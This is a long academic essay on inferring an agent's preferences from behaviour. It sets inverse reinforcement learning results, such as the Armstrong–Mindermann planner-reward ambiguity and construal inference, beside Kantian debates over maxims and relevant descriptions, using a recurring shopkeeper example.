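Researchers often deal with the ambiguity by adopting a convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour. Economists more often assume the reward for one action in each state, which they call an anchor. Kang's example is a study of bus maintenance in which the anchor is replacing an engine, and the investigator specifies its payoff in advance. At the fork, a learner that assumed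 a reward of 0 for going left and for staying at L or R would recover the true reward exactly. But it would assume the same about an agent that really had the shaped reward, and would then wrongly predict what that agent would do on the rerouted roads. Nobody can look up what a fair sale is worth to a shopkeeper the way an investigator can look up the price of a bus engine. Observing the demonstrator in several environments may be a better remedy for shaping, because under suitable conditions it can identify the reward up to a constant.

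### Mistaken models of the demonstrator

So far, the learner has known how the shopkeeper turns his wants into choices, apart from some random noise. Real people also make systematic mistakes, which can mislead a learner that expects only noise. Skalse and Abate show that a learner that assumes noisy rationality can misjudge how noisy the demonstrator is and still rank policies correctly, but any other wrong assumption about the demonstrator may make the ranking wrong. A learner that only needs to find the best policy has more room for error. In one version of the model, it succeeds as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A shopkeeper who habitually undercharges because he adds up badly would break even this condition, and the learner would wrongly conclude that he wants to undercharge.

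Impatience is another systematic departure. Someone may prefer 2 coins today to 3 tomorrow, yet prefer 3 coins in 31 days to 2 in 30. No constant discount factor fits this pattern, which behavioural scientists call hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such people's behaviour generally contains too little information to identify even the correct optimal policy, so a learner needs more than a realistic model of their impatience.

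### Demonstrators of unknown rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that isn't told how rational the demonstrator is. They describe the demonstrator by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner may be perfectly rational, or it may include forgetfulness, short-sightedness or poor arithmetic. Given the demonstrator's policy π, the learner looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

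The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since one can define a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A shopkeeper who always charges children a fair price could therefore want to cheat them, but be so bad at acting on that desire that he charges the fair price every time. Kant worried that hidden self-love might lie behind apparently dutiful acts, but he was thinking of cases where the act benefits the person who does it.

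Watching the shopkeeper in more places doesn't remove this possibility, because the learner can always attribute his behaviour there to his planner as well. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore regard the problem as worse than the familiar ambiguities, which a learner can in principle reduce by observing optimal behaviour in enough environments.

They construct three pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate, and each amounts to a strange story about the shopkeeper:

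| Planner | Reward | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do each thing he does for its own sake, never looks ahead and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does, and always does what he hates most |
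| Indifferent, which produces the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and sets his prices from habit |

Suppose the shopkeeper gives a customer too much change. The greedy story is that he wanted to give exactly that amount, the anti-greedy story is that he would have preferred any other amount, and the indifferent story is that he had no preference. All three predict his behaviour perfectly, because each contains his whole policy, but they imply different ways to help him. Someone who believed the greedy story would leave him alone, while a believer in the anti-greedy story would try to stop whatever he was about to do.

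A sensible explanation of behaviour also has an absurd counterpart that fits equally well. Suppose the shopkeeper values honesty and plans reasonably well, with a few known weaknesses. We can reverse the sign of his reward, so that it favours dishonesty, and pair it with a planner that first reverses the sign back and then plans as before. The new pair produces exactly the same policy, including the same mistakes, but it attributes the opposite preferences to him.

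### How much the learner could lose

To see how much this ignorance could matter, suppose an assistant takes over the shop for 100 sales and wants to serve the owner's goals, whatever they are. One possible reward gives 1 point for each fair price and 0 for each inflated one, and another does the reverse. If the assistant charges fairly 70 times, he falls 30 points short of the maximum under the first reward and 70 short under the second. Researchers call this shortfall regret. He minimises his worst-case regret by charging each price 50 times, which gives a regret of 50 under either reward, half the largest possible.

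The same reasoning applies to any reward between 0 and 1. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under a given reward over t steps. A policy that earns G has a regret of M − G. Under the mirror image, in which each reward x becomes 1 − x, the policy earns t − G and the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the largest regret possible under that reward, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

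Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this theorem for a machine that receives unreliable reward readings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a learner that observes behaviour that may not reflect what the person wants. In both cases the bound is severe because no possibility has been ruled out. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since readings that could be wrong in any way carry no information. The bound also concerns the worst case, so the possibility that a shopkeeper wants to be dishonest and fails every time counts as much as the possibility that the shopkeeper is honest. Most people would find honesty a far more natural explanation, and a learner might reflect this by giving simpler explanations more weight.

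### Why simplicity does not settle it

Simplicity does help when the learner already knows the planner. Shehab and colleagues study demonstrators whose rewards may change over time, and assume that they are noisily rational. Many sequences of rewards fit such a person's policy. Their method finds one with the fewest possible changes, and they prove that it always succeeds and runs in a reasonable time. If a shopkeeper's wants rarely change, this is a sensible way to choose among the sequences that fit.

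Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails when the planner is unknown as well. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any planner and reward that fit the policy. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy.
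2. A program for the policy needs only another short addition to become any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the addition says to give 1 point for whatever the policy does and then take the action with the most points.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

The indifferent story can be almost as short as the true explanation, even though an honest man's love of fair dealing explains thousands of sales at once. The indifferent story doesn't have to list those sales. Its planner can contain the whole program that describes the man's real wants and real planning, and use it to compute what he does, with the result labelled a habit. If the shortest such program has 10,000 bits and the relabelling takes 50, the indifferent story, absurd as it is, has 10,050 bits, and both explanations always make the same predictions.

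The counterpart with opposite wants is even harder to exclude, because the length of a program doesn't indicate which quantity to call the reward. Engineers write some programs to maximise rewards and others to minimise costs, and neither kind is longer. A program for the honest shopkeeper might equally well minimise a quantity called dishonesty. Someone who mistook that quantity for his reward would describe him as a lover of dishonesty who always chooses the least of it.

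Other measures of simplicity do no better. The greedy pair looks slow to run because it consults the whole policy once for each action it considers, so a learner might count running time as well as length. But Armstrong and Mindermann show how to rewrite the programs to avoid nearly all the extra work. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but the learner would still have to deal with mixtures, such as a shopkeeper who acts from habit on weekdays and follows the greedy story on Saturdays.

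### Testing the argument

The formal part of this argument depends on the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can express the short additions briefly. This definition nearly assumes what they want to prove, although ordinary programming languages do seem to satisfy it.

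Two explanations can also be nearly equal in simplicity but far apart in probability. In the theorem, explanations are comparable in simplicity if their lengths differ by no more than a modest number of bits. But a common kind of prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another. If the true explanation were even 50 bits shorter than the indifferent one, a learner with this prior would strongly prefer the truth. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it shows only that the lengths will be close. Which explanation the learner prefers may therefore depend on details of the description language that have nothing to do with the shopkeeper.

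They also claim that the true explanation is considerably *longer* than the degenerate ones, which would close this gap. They offer only informal arguments for this conjecture. One is that human biases take a great deal of information to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation must include the size of each such effect, whereas under the greedy explanation every purchase is exactly what the buyer wanted. Another argument is that people disagree about which choices are rational. Judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and some people change their minds when they hear the opposing case. The final argument is that thinkers have sought a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

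The argument from biases seems the best of these, but the indifferent story must also reproduce the effect of every bias. The true explanation adds the information that they *are* biases, and it isn't obvious how many bits that takes. The argument from disagreement works only if the right explanation of a person is the one that people would endorse on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann do define a reasonable explanation by human judgements of rationality, and compare their result to Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". But if the shopkeeper acts on one maxim and not another, that is a fact about his mind, whatever his neighbours think of his rationality. Their disagreement would show that the fact is hard to find, but it may still take few bits to state.

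Even without the conjecture, simplicity gives the learner no dependable reason to prefer the true explanation. It also gives no reason to prefer the true reward to its opposite. This second part of the argument needs the fewest assumptions about language.

These results all concern what a learner can infer from behaviour, but there may be other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She is rational on both accounts, but her goals are opposite. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and does not use Bob's manner, which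 would suggest that she wants the money. But the observer would need to know that the part that seems to estimate her chances really does so, which is hard to establish about a brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". The assumption that people are noisily rational is false, and the assumption that the truth is simple is too weak on its own, but they see plenty of room for other assumptions in between. A learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and it cannot get these from observation alone. People must already have some, because the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, and yet people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Their agreement doesn't make the assumptions true. A whole town might assume that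 shopkeepers are honest only to keep their customers, and be wrong about one of them.

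## The view that the agent's own intention settles the description

O'Neill's answer to Anscombe starts from the fact that each agent acts on some principle of his own, whatever observers assume about it. In *Acting on Principle* (1975), she argued that nobody needs to stipulate which description of an act is relevant, because Kant's universal law test applies to the principle on which the agent acts or proposes to act. She wrote, in a passage that Timmons quotes, that the test "incorporates a solution to the problem of relevant descriptions". An act may have many true descriptions, but only the few under which the agent acted belong in his maxim.

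The case of the borrower who dreamt of a heron supports this view. He made a false promise the morning after such a dream, but he would have made the same promise after a dreamless night, because he needed money and thought he could get it by lying. The dream played no part in his decision, so the heron maxim, which passes the test, isn't his maxim. If he keeps adding details until he finds a version that passes, he is looking for an excuse while still acting on the principle of getting money by deceit, which is the principle he ought to test.

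On this view, there is a fact about which maxim is right, even if nobody knows it. Mandle, in *Maxims*, makes the stronger claim that a maxim is a causal law that explains a person's actions, much like a law of nature but limited to that person. If so, an observer who attributes the wrong maxim to the shopkeeper has misidentified a cause, like an engineer who blames the wrong beam for a collapse.

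If someone sincerely holds a maxim full of rare details, as Parfit's strawberry thief does, then on this view that is the maxim to test, and it would seem to pass. O'Neill could reply, very likely correctly, that such people hardly exist, but her solution would still give the wrong verdict on any who did.

### Acting and assessing

O'Neill accepted that her solution limits what the test can show, because people are sometimes ignorant, biased or self-deceived, and their maxims reflect it. Suppose a shopkeeper's scales have slipped, so that he unknowingly sells fifteen ounces of sugar as a pound. His maxim is to give full weight, which passes the test, even though his customers get less than they paid for.

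She therefore distinguished contexts of action, in which someone is deciding what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which someone judges an act from an idealised point of view, free of the agent's errors. In a context of action, she argued, the best anyone can do is act on a maxim he has examined carefully. On her reading, Kant's theory explains "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". She had considered several proposed standards of relevance for contexts of assessment and found none acceptable.

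Timmons calls this quite a retreat, since moral theories usually aim to establish which acts really are right. He also finds a tension in O'Neill's position. She urges people to rid their maxims of ignorance and bias, but nobody has to cure all his ignorance before he acts. The shopkeeper needn't learn which nerves move his hand towards the scales, but he should learn that the scales are wrong. To tell these two kinds of ignorance apart, he seems to need the standard of moral relevance that O'Neill tried to do without.

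A learner doesn't fit neatly into either context. It observes from outside, as an assessor does, but its task is to identify what the agent was acting on. That includes the shopkeeper's false belief about his scales, so someone who reported that his principle was to sell fifteen ounces as a pound would have misunderstood him. The retreat that troubles Timmons is therefore no problem for a learner whose task is only to understand the shopkeeper. It is more of a problem if the learner is meant to find out from him how one ought to treat customers, because a carefully examined maxim can still rest on a mistake.

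The learner's main difficulty is that it has to discover the agent's intention, whereas a shopkeeper applying O'Neill's solution can start from his own. The solution guarantees that a right description exists but doesn't help the learner find it.

### Kant's doubt about motives

O'Neill thinks that whenever we act intentionally we have at least one maxim, and can say what it is if we reflect. Kant was less confident. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he doubts that anyone, even the agent himself, can be certain that the agent acted from duty, because moral worth depends on inner principles that one does not see.

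Kant denies only that we can be completely certain of our motives, which leaves room for better and worse evidence. He is particularly worried that we credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have, and he says that anyone who looks closely at human conduct keeps running into "the dear self". He doesn't consider the man who mistakes his own honesty for greed. So his argument weakens a shopkeeper's claim to have acted from duty, but leaves a confession of self-interest nearly as credible as before. Kant may be too suspicious here, since people sometimes play down a kindness by saying that they had nothing better to do.

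O'Neill and Kant may also be thinking of different parts of a maxim. A person can usually report the circumstances and the act fairly reliably. A shopkeeper, for example, knows that he charges children the price on the slate. But he might be wrong about whether he does it for their sake or for the sake of his trade, and this purpose separates the maxim of honesty from the maxim of custom.

Kant could accept the doubt because his ethics doesn't depend on resolving it. He writes that reason requires honesty in friendship even if there has never yet been an honest friend. A learner whose only evidence is what people have done can't set the question aside.

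### Asking the agent

The shopkeeper's own account of why he prices fairly is evidence of his motive, but it is also more behaviour to interpret. A man who wants to keep his customers has good reason to call himself honest. Suppose that 9 in 10 shopkeepers who price fairly out of duty would say so, and that 8 in 10 of those who only want custom would also claim duty. A learner that starts with the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of duty from 50 per cent to about 53 after a claim of duty. An admission that he does it for the trade would be more informative, because on these figures a shopkeeper who acts from duty is half as likely to make it as one who only wants custom.

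People's testimony about their own maxims is least useful when they have a wrongful maxim to hide. O'Neill points out that a false promise succeeds only if the person who accepts it doesn't know the promiser's real maxim. So a borrower who never means to repay will describe his intentions as an honest borrower would.

Observers can check what people say against what they do. O'Neill's example is a couple who practise neither celibacy nor contraception and insist that they never meant to have more children. When people's professed intentions ignore the normal, predictable results of their conduct, she says, we conclude that they had other intentions, unless they are amazingly ignorant. This check is sensible, but it can't separate two motives whose predictable results are the same. The honest shopkeeper and the one who wants repeat business both foresee that a fair price will bring the child's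 mother back. The exception for ignorance also means that an observer who uses the check must assume something about what the couple believe.

For these reasons, an agent's testimony should be better evidence of his beliefs than of his ultimate ends. The shopkeeper has little motive to lie about whether he thinks travellers return to his shop, and his answer can change what we infer about him from his prices. Engineers can likewise tell a model the purpose of a task when they give it demonstrations, and experiments can test whether this works.

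### How general a maxim is

Suppose the shopkeeper has told the whole truth about his intentions. He meant to charge this child a penny for her sugar, to keep one price for everyone, to keep his customers, and to prosper. He acted on all four, and each after the first explains the one before it, but it still isn't clear which is his maxim.

O'Neill's later account, in *Consistency in action* (1990), offers a partial answer. As Timmons summarises it, maxims are fundamental intentions, which describe the agent's act and circumstances in fairly general terms and guide him towards more specific maxims in particular situations. The shopkeeper's chalking a price on the slate and weighing the sugar with care would then be ways of carrying out a principle of fair dealing, or of keeping customers. The maxim leaves out incidental details such as the colour of the chalk, because the shopkeeper doesn't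 use them to decide anything else.

Timmons objects that descriptions can be more or less general, and that it isn't clear how to choose the appropriate level. The choice affects the verdict, because "Keep one price for everyone" passes the universal law test but "Do whatever makes me prosper" fails it. The shopkeeper couldn't will that his suppliers cheat him whenever they would profit from it.

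Hoesch and Sticker (2021) show in *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* that even an innocent maxim can become too general to pass the Formula of Universal Law. Their example is the maxim of keeping promises to friends. If it means keeping them no matter what, a man who owes me money may lend his last coins to a friend for luxuries because he promised to, and I can't will that as a universal law. If it means keeping them as long as nothing else is at stake, it gives him no guidance when he has to choose between the friend and the debt.

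A learner can make some progress on the question of levels by watching which intention the agent abandons when two conflict. If the shopkeeper gives up his single price on the last day of trading, it was a means to something else. If he keeps it at a loss, he wasn't pricing fairly just to prosper. This gives the word "fundamental" a meaning that observation can provide evidence about. But this method ranks the shopkeeper's intentions without showing which one a Kantian should test, and it works only if a conflict arises while the learner is watching.

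### Parfit's egoist

Parfit's objection concerns people whose most fundamental maxim is very general. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) imagines an egoist who acts on the maxim "do whatever is best for me". The egoist keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. He could not will his maxim as a universal law. If every act on a maxim that fails this test is wrong, then he does wrong when he pays his debts, which is absurd. Parfit calls such maxims mixed, because acting on them is wrong on some occasions and not on others. As with the strawberry thief, Parfit would test a morally relevant description of the act instead.

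Some Kantians reply that the test was only ever about maxims, so the payment can be right while something is wrong with the way the egoist makes it. Parfit thinks this reply fails when no duty is involved, because an egoist who takes medicine for a cold does not act wrongly in any sense. Hoesch and Sticker disagree. They argue that the egoist would have taken the medicine even if he had been told that a dying stranger needed all that was left, so he was already prepared to let a stranger die for the sake of his cold.

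A learner needs to know the agent's intention, whether or not this reply's moral verdict is right. On Parfit's narrow descriptions, an egoist who rescues a child for a reward has the same maxim as a saint who rescues one from duty, since both do the same thing in the same situation. A learner that recovered only maxims of this kind couldn't predict which of them would attempt a rescue without a reward. It also couldn't rule out egoism by watching any number of good deeds if each one also benefited the agent.

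Kantians still have to explain how a test of maxims can be used to judge acts. Hoesch and Sticker propose that an act is permissible if someone could perform it on at least one permissible maxim, and that a permissible maxim may mention only morally relevant features. The egoist may pay his debt because an honest person could pay it too, and nobody may steal the strawberry eater's wallet. These results are sensible, but the proposal gives up much of O'Neill's solution, because the agent's own maxim no longer determines whether his act is permissible, and whoever applies the rule has to know in advance which features are relevant.

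In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) judged that the earlier replies to Parfit had failed. Kahn draws on the *Metaphysics of Morals* to show how the universal law test can separately determine the moral status of particular acts, types of act and maxims. A Kantian could then approve of this payment, and of paying debts in general, while still condemning the egoist's maxim.

A more recent paper, *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, goes further in O'Neill's direction. It argues that the test applies to a maxim as a particular person holds it, and that verdicts on maxims in the abstract are generalisations from such cases. One reason is that people's beliefs partly determine what they can will. Someone who thinks perpetual motion impossible cannot will to build a perpetual motion machine, but John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century clergyman who thought it possible,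 could. Two people might therefore state their maxims in the same words and get different results from the test, so an observer applying it has to know a person's beliefs as well as their words.

### Inferring how the demonstrator saw the situation

Beliefs matter just as much in inverse reinforcement learning. Its basic assumption, according to Rawat and Rust, is that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. In practice, the learner usually treats those beliefs as correct.

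A situation distinguishes two principles only if the demonstrator sees it as the learner supposes. The sale to the lone traveller is the learner's best evidence of whether the shopkeeper acts on the maxim of honesty or the maxim of custom, but only if the shopkeeper expects the traveller not to return. If he believes that travellers come back, he will charge fairly on either maxim, and the sale does not show which one he holds.

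People often plan with an incomplete picture even when all the facts are in front of them, as Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, found. They call such a picture a construal, meaning the selection of causes and effects that a person takes into account. A person crossing a living room might consider how the coffee table will move when he pulls it, ignore the couch behind him, and fall over it. In their model, the value of a construal c is

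VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the situation were exactly as the construal represents it, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real situation, and |c| is the number of things the person has to keep in mind. Thinking about the couch is worth the effort only if the couch is in the way.

In their first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each containing seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted a good planner would attend to. Because such ratings depend on people's reflections about their own past awareness, Ho and colleagues added a memory test. Participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. Some obstacles in these mazes lay far from the best route but mattered a great deal for finding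 it. The model predicted both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence. Removing the model's predictions from a statistical analysis that included ten rival predictors worsened the fit more than removing any of the rivals. Here, people's reports about their own attention agreed with a test that didn't rely on those reports, though noticing an obstacle is much simpler than knowing one's motives.

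A learner can treat the construal as a second unknown and infer it together with the reward. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write this as

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

where ζ is the observed behaviour, R is the reward and T̃ stands for the transition probabilities as the demonstrator construes them. The last factor is the learner's prior, which is how likely it thought each combination before it saw anything.

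In their example, Alice wants coffee and can get it from a bakery or a fast food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through a building, which is unlocked, though Alice may not know that it is. Suppose she goes to her favourite 9 times in 10 when she thinks she can reach both places, and when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one. On her first trip she can reach the bakery directly from the street, and she goes there. On the next two trips she would have to cut through the building to reach it, and she goes to the restaurant.

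| Alice's preference and knowledge | Probability of the first trip | Probability of each later trip | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the building is unlocked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers the restaurant, knows the building is unlocked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers the bakery, thinks the building is locked | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant, thinks the building is locked | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

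A learner that assumes Alice knows about the building compares only the top two rows and concludes, with 90 per cent confidence, that she prefers the restaurant. A learner that starts with all four rows equally likely concludes, with about 83 per cent confidence, that she prefers the bakery.

This success depends on the learner's prior and on the first trip, when Alice could get to the bakery without using the building. If the learner had seen only the later trips, it would have given the restaurant a probability of about 64 per cent, even with all four rows under consideration. If its prior probability that Alice did not know about the building had been below about 8 per cent, it would still have favoured the restaurant after all three trips.

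Rane and colleagues ran a fuller version of this with simulated demonstrators in three grid mazes. The mazes contained solid blocks, some with pale notches that could be walked through, but some demonstrators treated every block as solid. A learner that inferred only rewards did well when the demonstrator treated the notches as passable. But one demonstrator preferred a pink goal and reached it in only one of the three mazes because it treated every block as solid. The learner inferred with high confidence that this demonstrator preferred the yellow goal. A learner that also inferred the construal identified the preference correctly.

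They then showed the same four kinds of demonstrator to 100 people. In three cases 98 or 99 per cent judged the demonstrator's preference correctly, and in the difficult case 70 per cent did. The judgements correlated more closely with the joint learner (0.97) than with the reward-only learner (0.76), but with only four cases these correlations are weak evidence. The instructions also helped participants a good deal by explaining that people might not notice the notches, and that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can infer a preference when they know what kind of oversight to expect, but not how they would come to suspect the oversight without being told.

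Conversely, the demonstrator may see something that the learner has missed. A shopkeeper who charges one traveller less than another may have noticed that the first was ill.

Later, in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely a learner can measure what someone overlooks. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with traffic cones, patches of ice and parked cars, and assigned each driver tendencies to notice or ignore each kind of object. Given the rewards, the learner estimated these tendencies from 125 trips per driver. Its estimates were good for cones and much worse for parked cars, although overlooking a parked car is far more dangerous.

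The simulated drivers decide what to attend to by weighing the benefit of noticing an object against the effort of keeping it in mind and any bias they have. Hitting a cone loses a driver 10 points, so a driver with a bias of 20 points against noticing cones runs into them, and the learner can detect the bias. Hitting a parked car loses 100 points and ends the trip. A driver with a bias of 20 or even 50 points against noticing parked cars will still notice those in his path, so the learner can't tell a bias of 20 from one of 50. Banerjee and colleagues also tried the method on real traffic scenes, but with artificial drivers, so we don't yet know how well it works on people.

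All these learners chose from a short list of ways the demonstrator might see the situation. Without such a list, the problem of unknown planners returns, because a learner free to attribute any belief can make almost any goal fit. A shopkeeper who charges the fair price might be a cheat who mistakenly believes he is charging twice what is fair. Rane and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only two construals, one with the notches and one without, and they acknowledge that real situations contain countless more features. They knew which two to include because they had designed the mazes. Someone who studies a shopkeeper has to decide which of his possible beliefs and oversights to consider before his behaviour can be evidence for or against any of them.

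## The view that a learner must bring a standard of relevance

O'Neill answers Anscombe by using the agent's own maxim to settle how to describe his act. But a shopkeeper who has never learned that it matters whether a child can count her change will not mention it in his maxim, however honestly he examines himself. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), the philosopher Barbara Herman therefore adds to Kant's theory the claim that people need an upbringing that teaches them what to notice before they reason about what to do.

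### Rules of moral salience

Herman calls the lessons of this upbringing "rules of moral salience". *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (O'Neill, 2004) quotes her as saying that a moral agent must be "trained to perceive situations in terms of their morally significant features". *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) gives each rule the form "x is morally salient", where x might be a lie, a theft or a chance to help someone.

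The rules determine what a maxim has to mention, but they don't forbid or require any action. Under the rule about lies, a shopkeeper who is about to lie has to mention the lie in his maxim. He may go ahead only if the maxim passes the universal law test. When a child comes in with a coin, the shopkeeper's training makes him see a customer who can't check the price. If he is tempted, he forms the maxim of overcharging such customers to make money, which fails the test. His training doesn't draw his attention to dreams about herons, so he never considers a maxim that mentions such a dream.

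People learn these rules from those around them, and could have learned different ones. Parents in a trading town might raise their children to see travellers only as a business opportunity. A shopkeeper raised there might test the maxim of charging what each customer will pay, find nothing wrong with it, and never notice that some customers can't tell what a fair price is.

Herman wants the rules to rest on more than local custom. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, explains that Herman traces them to what Kant calls the fact of reason, our basic awareness that morality binds us. Herman thinks this awareness of ourselves as moral agents directs us to the features of human agency that matter. Vaccarino Bremner doubts that Kant's text supports this. Kant goes straight from the moral law to the universal law formula in the passage Herman relies on, so he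 may mean only the formula when he writes "the moral law". The formula applies to maxims that someone has already stated, so it couldn't tell people how to state them.

Tsu objects that a person can hold only a limited number of rules, but almost any feature can matter in some context. The colour of a man's shoelaces is normally irrelevant, but it matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones. Herman could answer that the rule about promises covers this case, since anyone who takes promises seriously will look out for whatever he promised. Tsu replies that a man might take them seriously and still fail to notice his laces after a long day's work. This shows that having the rule doesn't guarantee noticing, but the laces may still matter only because of the promise. A short list of rules may therefore cover an unlimited number of features if the agent knows the facts that connect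 them to the rules. A learner often won't know these facts, and someone who watches the man choose yellow laces without having heard about the promise will conclude that he likes yellow.

### Humanity as the standard

Timmons looks for the standard in Kant's Formula of the End in Itself, which he calls the humanity formula. He treats the universal law formula as a procedure for deciding what to do, and the humanity formula as an explanation of what makes acts right or wrong, namely their effects on humanity in oneself or in others. "Humanity" here means people's capacity to reason, set themselves ends and act on principle, together with the natural tendencies that support it, such as self-preservation. If these effects make acts right or wrong, a maxim has to include them.

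Timmons makes this more definite by using the duties Kant lists in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Words like "lying", "avarice", "servility" and "malice" briefly describe acts that bear on humanity, so an agent whose act fits one of these descriptions has to include that description in his maxim. Other facts matter only in some cases. Kant asks whether people should economise in old age or already in youth, so someone's age can be relevant to a maxim about thrift but irrelevant to most others.

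On this proposal, the borrower may add a detail to his maxim only if it bears on humanity. His dream about a heron doesn't, so he has to leave it out. The householder who lies to a murderer has to include in his maxim both that he is lying and that he is saving a life.

Timmons also considers whether logic alone could supply a standard of relevance. Logic might exclude proper names, because an act isn't right just because Mark Timmons performed it, but it doesn't settle whether dreams are relevant. He agrees with the philosopher R. M. Hare that when we decide which features matter morally, "we are already in the moral business".

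### Whether the standard does the work of the test

If so, the universal law test may be redundant. A borrower who knows that he is deceiving someone for gain, and that doing so violates that person's humanity, already knows that his act is wrong. Timmons raises this objection himself and replies that people like to make exceptions for themselves, and that the test exposes the exception by making them imagine everyone doing the same. He also thinks the test helps when relevant features conflict, as in the householder's case, because it gives the agent an impartial point of view. The first reply is convincing, but it reduces the test to a safeguard against self-deception. The second is harder to accept, because Kant's readers have used the test to reach opposite verdicts on the householder's lie.

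Another worry is that the standard of relevance may itself depend on the moral test. Marcus Singer, whom Timmons quotes, argued that we can't tell whether an act treats someone merely as a means until we have judged it wrong by some other standard. Timmons accepts that maxims will have moral content before we test them. He denies that this is a vicious circle, because he thinks the test was never meant to derive moral conclusions from neutral descriptions. His answer works if we can recognise some violations of humanity directly. That seems possible when a trader cheats a child, but much less so in the disputes where people most want a test.

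Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, thinks that no reply of this kind can succeed. The universal law formula seems to need a separate account of moral sensibility, the ability to see what matters morally in a situation, but she argues that any such account would make the formula superfluous. She therefore treats the formula itself as Kant's account of that ability. To do this, she rejects the usual assumption that a principle is universal only if it holds for every act of the type it specifies. On that assumption, someone has to sort acts into types before applying a principle, and needs a standard for sorting them. Without the assumption, seeing what matters and applying the formula might be a single ability. The formula would then no longer risk being superfluous, but it would also seem that nobody could write the standard down separately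 and give it to a learner who lacked it.

A learner that knows beforehand what matters in fair dealing can still learn from demonstrations, because knowing which features matter doesn't tell it what a particular person does about them. Suppose that, by the learner's standard, the relevant features are whether the customer can check the price, whether she will come back, and whether anyone is listening. That gives 2³ = 8 kinds of situation and, with two possible prices in each, 2⁸ = 256 possible policies, including an honest shopkeeper's and a cheat's. If the shopkeeper is consistent, one sale of each kind is enough to identify his policy, though not his reasons for it. If the learner also had to consider two irrelevant features, such as whether the customer is wearing a hat and whether the shopkeeper dreamt the night before, it would face 32 kinds of situation and more than four billion possible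 policies. The standard makes the demonstrations informative by reducing the number of policies the learner has to choose between.

### Rules for a spectator

O'Neill has two reservations about Herman's rules of salience. In *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, she doubts that Kant's remarks on the fact of reason can support them, because those remarks concern the status of practical reason and not judgement. Her other reservation, which Vaccarino Bremner reports, is that such rules suit a spectator better than someone who has to act. An agent deciding what to do can't perceive the features of his act, because it doesn't exist yet. Noticing the features of his situation is useful as an "early warning system", but someone who notices bullying still has to decide whether to intervene.

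Kant also saw that there can't be rules for how to follow rules, a difficulty O'Neill discusses in *From Principles to Practice*. For example, a rule that marks lies as salient doesn't settle whether "your obedient servant" is a lie. He therefore regarded judgement as a talent that people can only practise.

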